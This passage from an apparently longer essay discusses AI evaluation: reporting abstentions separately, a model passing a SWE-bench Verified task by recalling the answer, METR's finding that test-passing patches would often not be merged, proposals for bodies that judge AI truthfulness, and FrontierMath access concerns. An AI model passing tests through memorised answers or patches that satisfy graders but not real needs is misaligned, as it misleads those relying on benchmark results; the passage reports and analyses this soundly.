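Neergaard and colleagues' own results show why it helps to report wrong answers and abstentions separately. They gave three small models yes-or-no questions and allowed them to say "I don't know". Qwen2.5 was right 72% of the time and wrong 19%, while Phi-4 was right 61% and wrong 38%. A score that counted only right answers would show the 11-point gap between them but not that Phi-4 gave twice as many wrong answers. DeepSeek-7B abstained on 42% of the questions and was still wrong on 44%, so a model that often abstains can still answer many questions it gets wrong.

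A model can also do well on a benchmark by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which later release had added it. Its repair passed, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

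Conversely, passing the tests may not satisfy the people who maintain the software. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review repairs that the automatic grader had scored as correct. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) The maintainers' decisions are useful, but they depend partly on the maintainers' own standards, so they measure something different from whether a repair fixes the bug. METR also rewarded the maintainers for approval by paying them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

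### Institutions that judge AI statements

Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that institutions should judge the truth of what AI systems say. Laws against lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to apply to a chatbot, and nobody can hold a chatbot personally liable as they might an employee. They suggested two kinds of body:

- Adjudication bodies would evaluate a particular statement when someone challenged it.
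- Certification bodies would assess whether a system is robustly truthful.

Companies could set up these bodies themselves, governments could require them by law, or existing institutions could take on the work. The bodies would mainly look for negligent falsehoods, and the minimum standard could rise as systems improved. An adjudicator would therefore not need to be infallible about brains to rule against Reply B.

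Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship or propaganda. It could also entrench today's opinions by accident. A certification body in 1543, for example, might well have approved of LatGPT's answer about Copernicus. To reduce these risks, they want rules that target egregious untruths and leave room for reasonable disagreement. They also think that AI systems should be free to propose alternative theories, that adjudicators shouldn't rely heavily on precedent, and that the rules shouldn't lead to restrictions on human speech.

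These safeguards make sense only if the body's verdicts can be false. If the verdicts determined what was true, a government that took control of the body would change the truth about brains or planets, and nobody could accuse it of propaganda. So we need to distinguish evidence from truth even to explain what would be wrong with a government taking control.

Organisations that test AI models now do some of the work of certification, although they mostly measure ability at tasks such as mathematics and programming. They also check the tests themselves: Epoch AI, for example, labels the test *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". But these organisations also have problems of independence. OpenAI audits tests that its own models take, so it has some reason to blame the tests when its models fail, though it publishes examples that others can check.

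OpenAI also funded FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to all 290 non-public problems in the easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 hardest problems with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest, which makes it possible to check whether this access gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of those whose solutions were held back. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

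None of these organisations is an adjudication body in Evans and colleagues' sense. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has misled her about her brain can't ask Epoch AI or METR for a ruling. She has to check the claim herself or find someone better placed to judge it.
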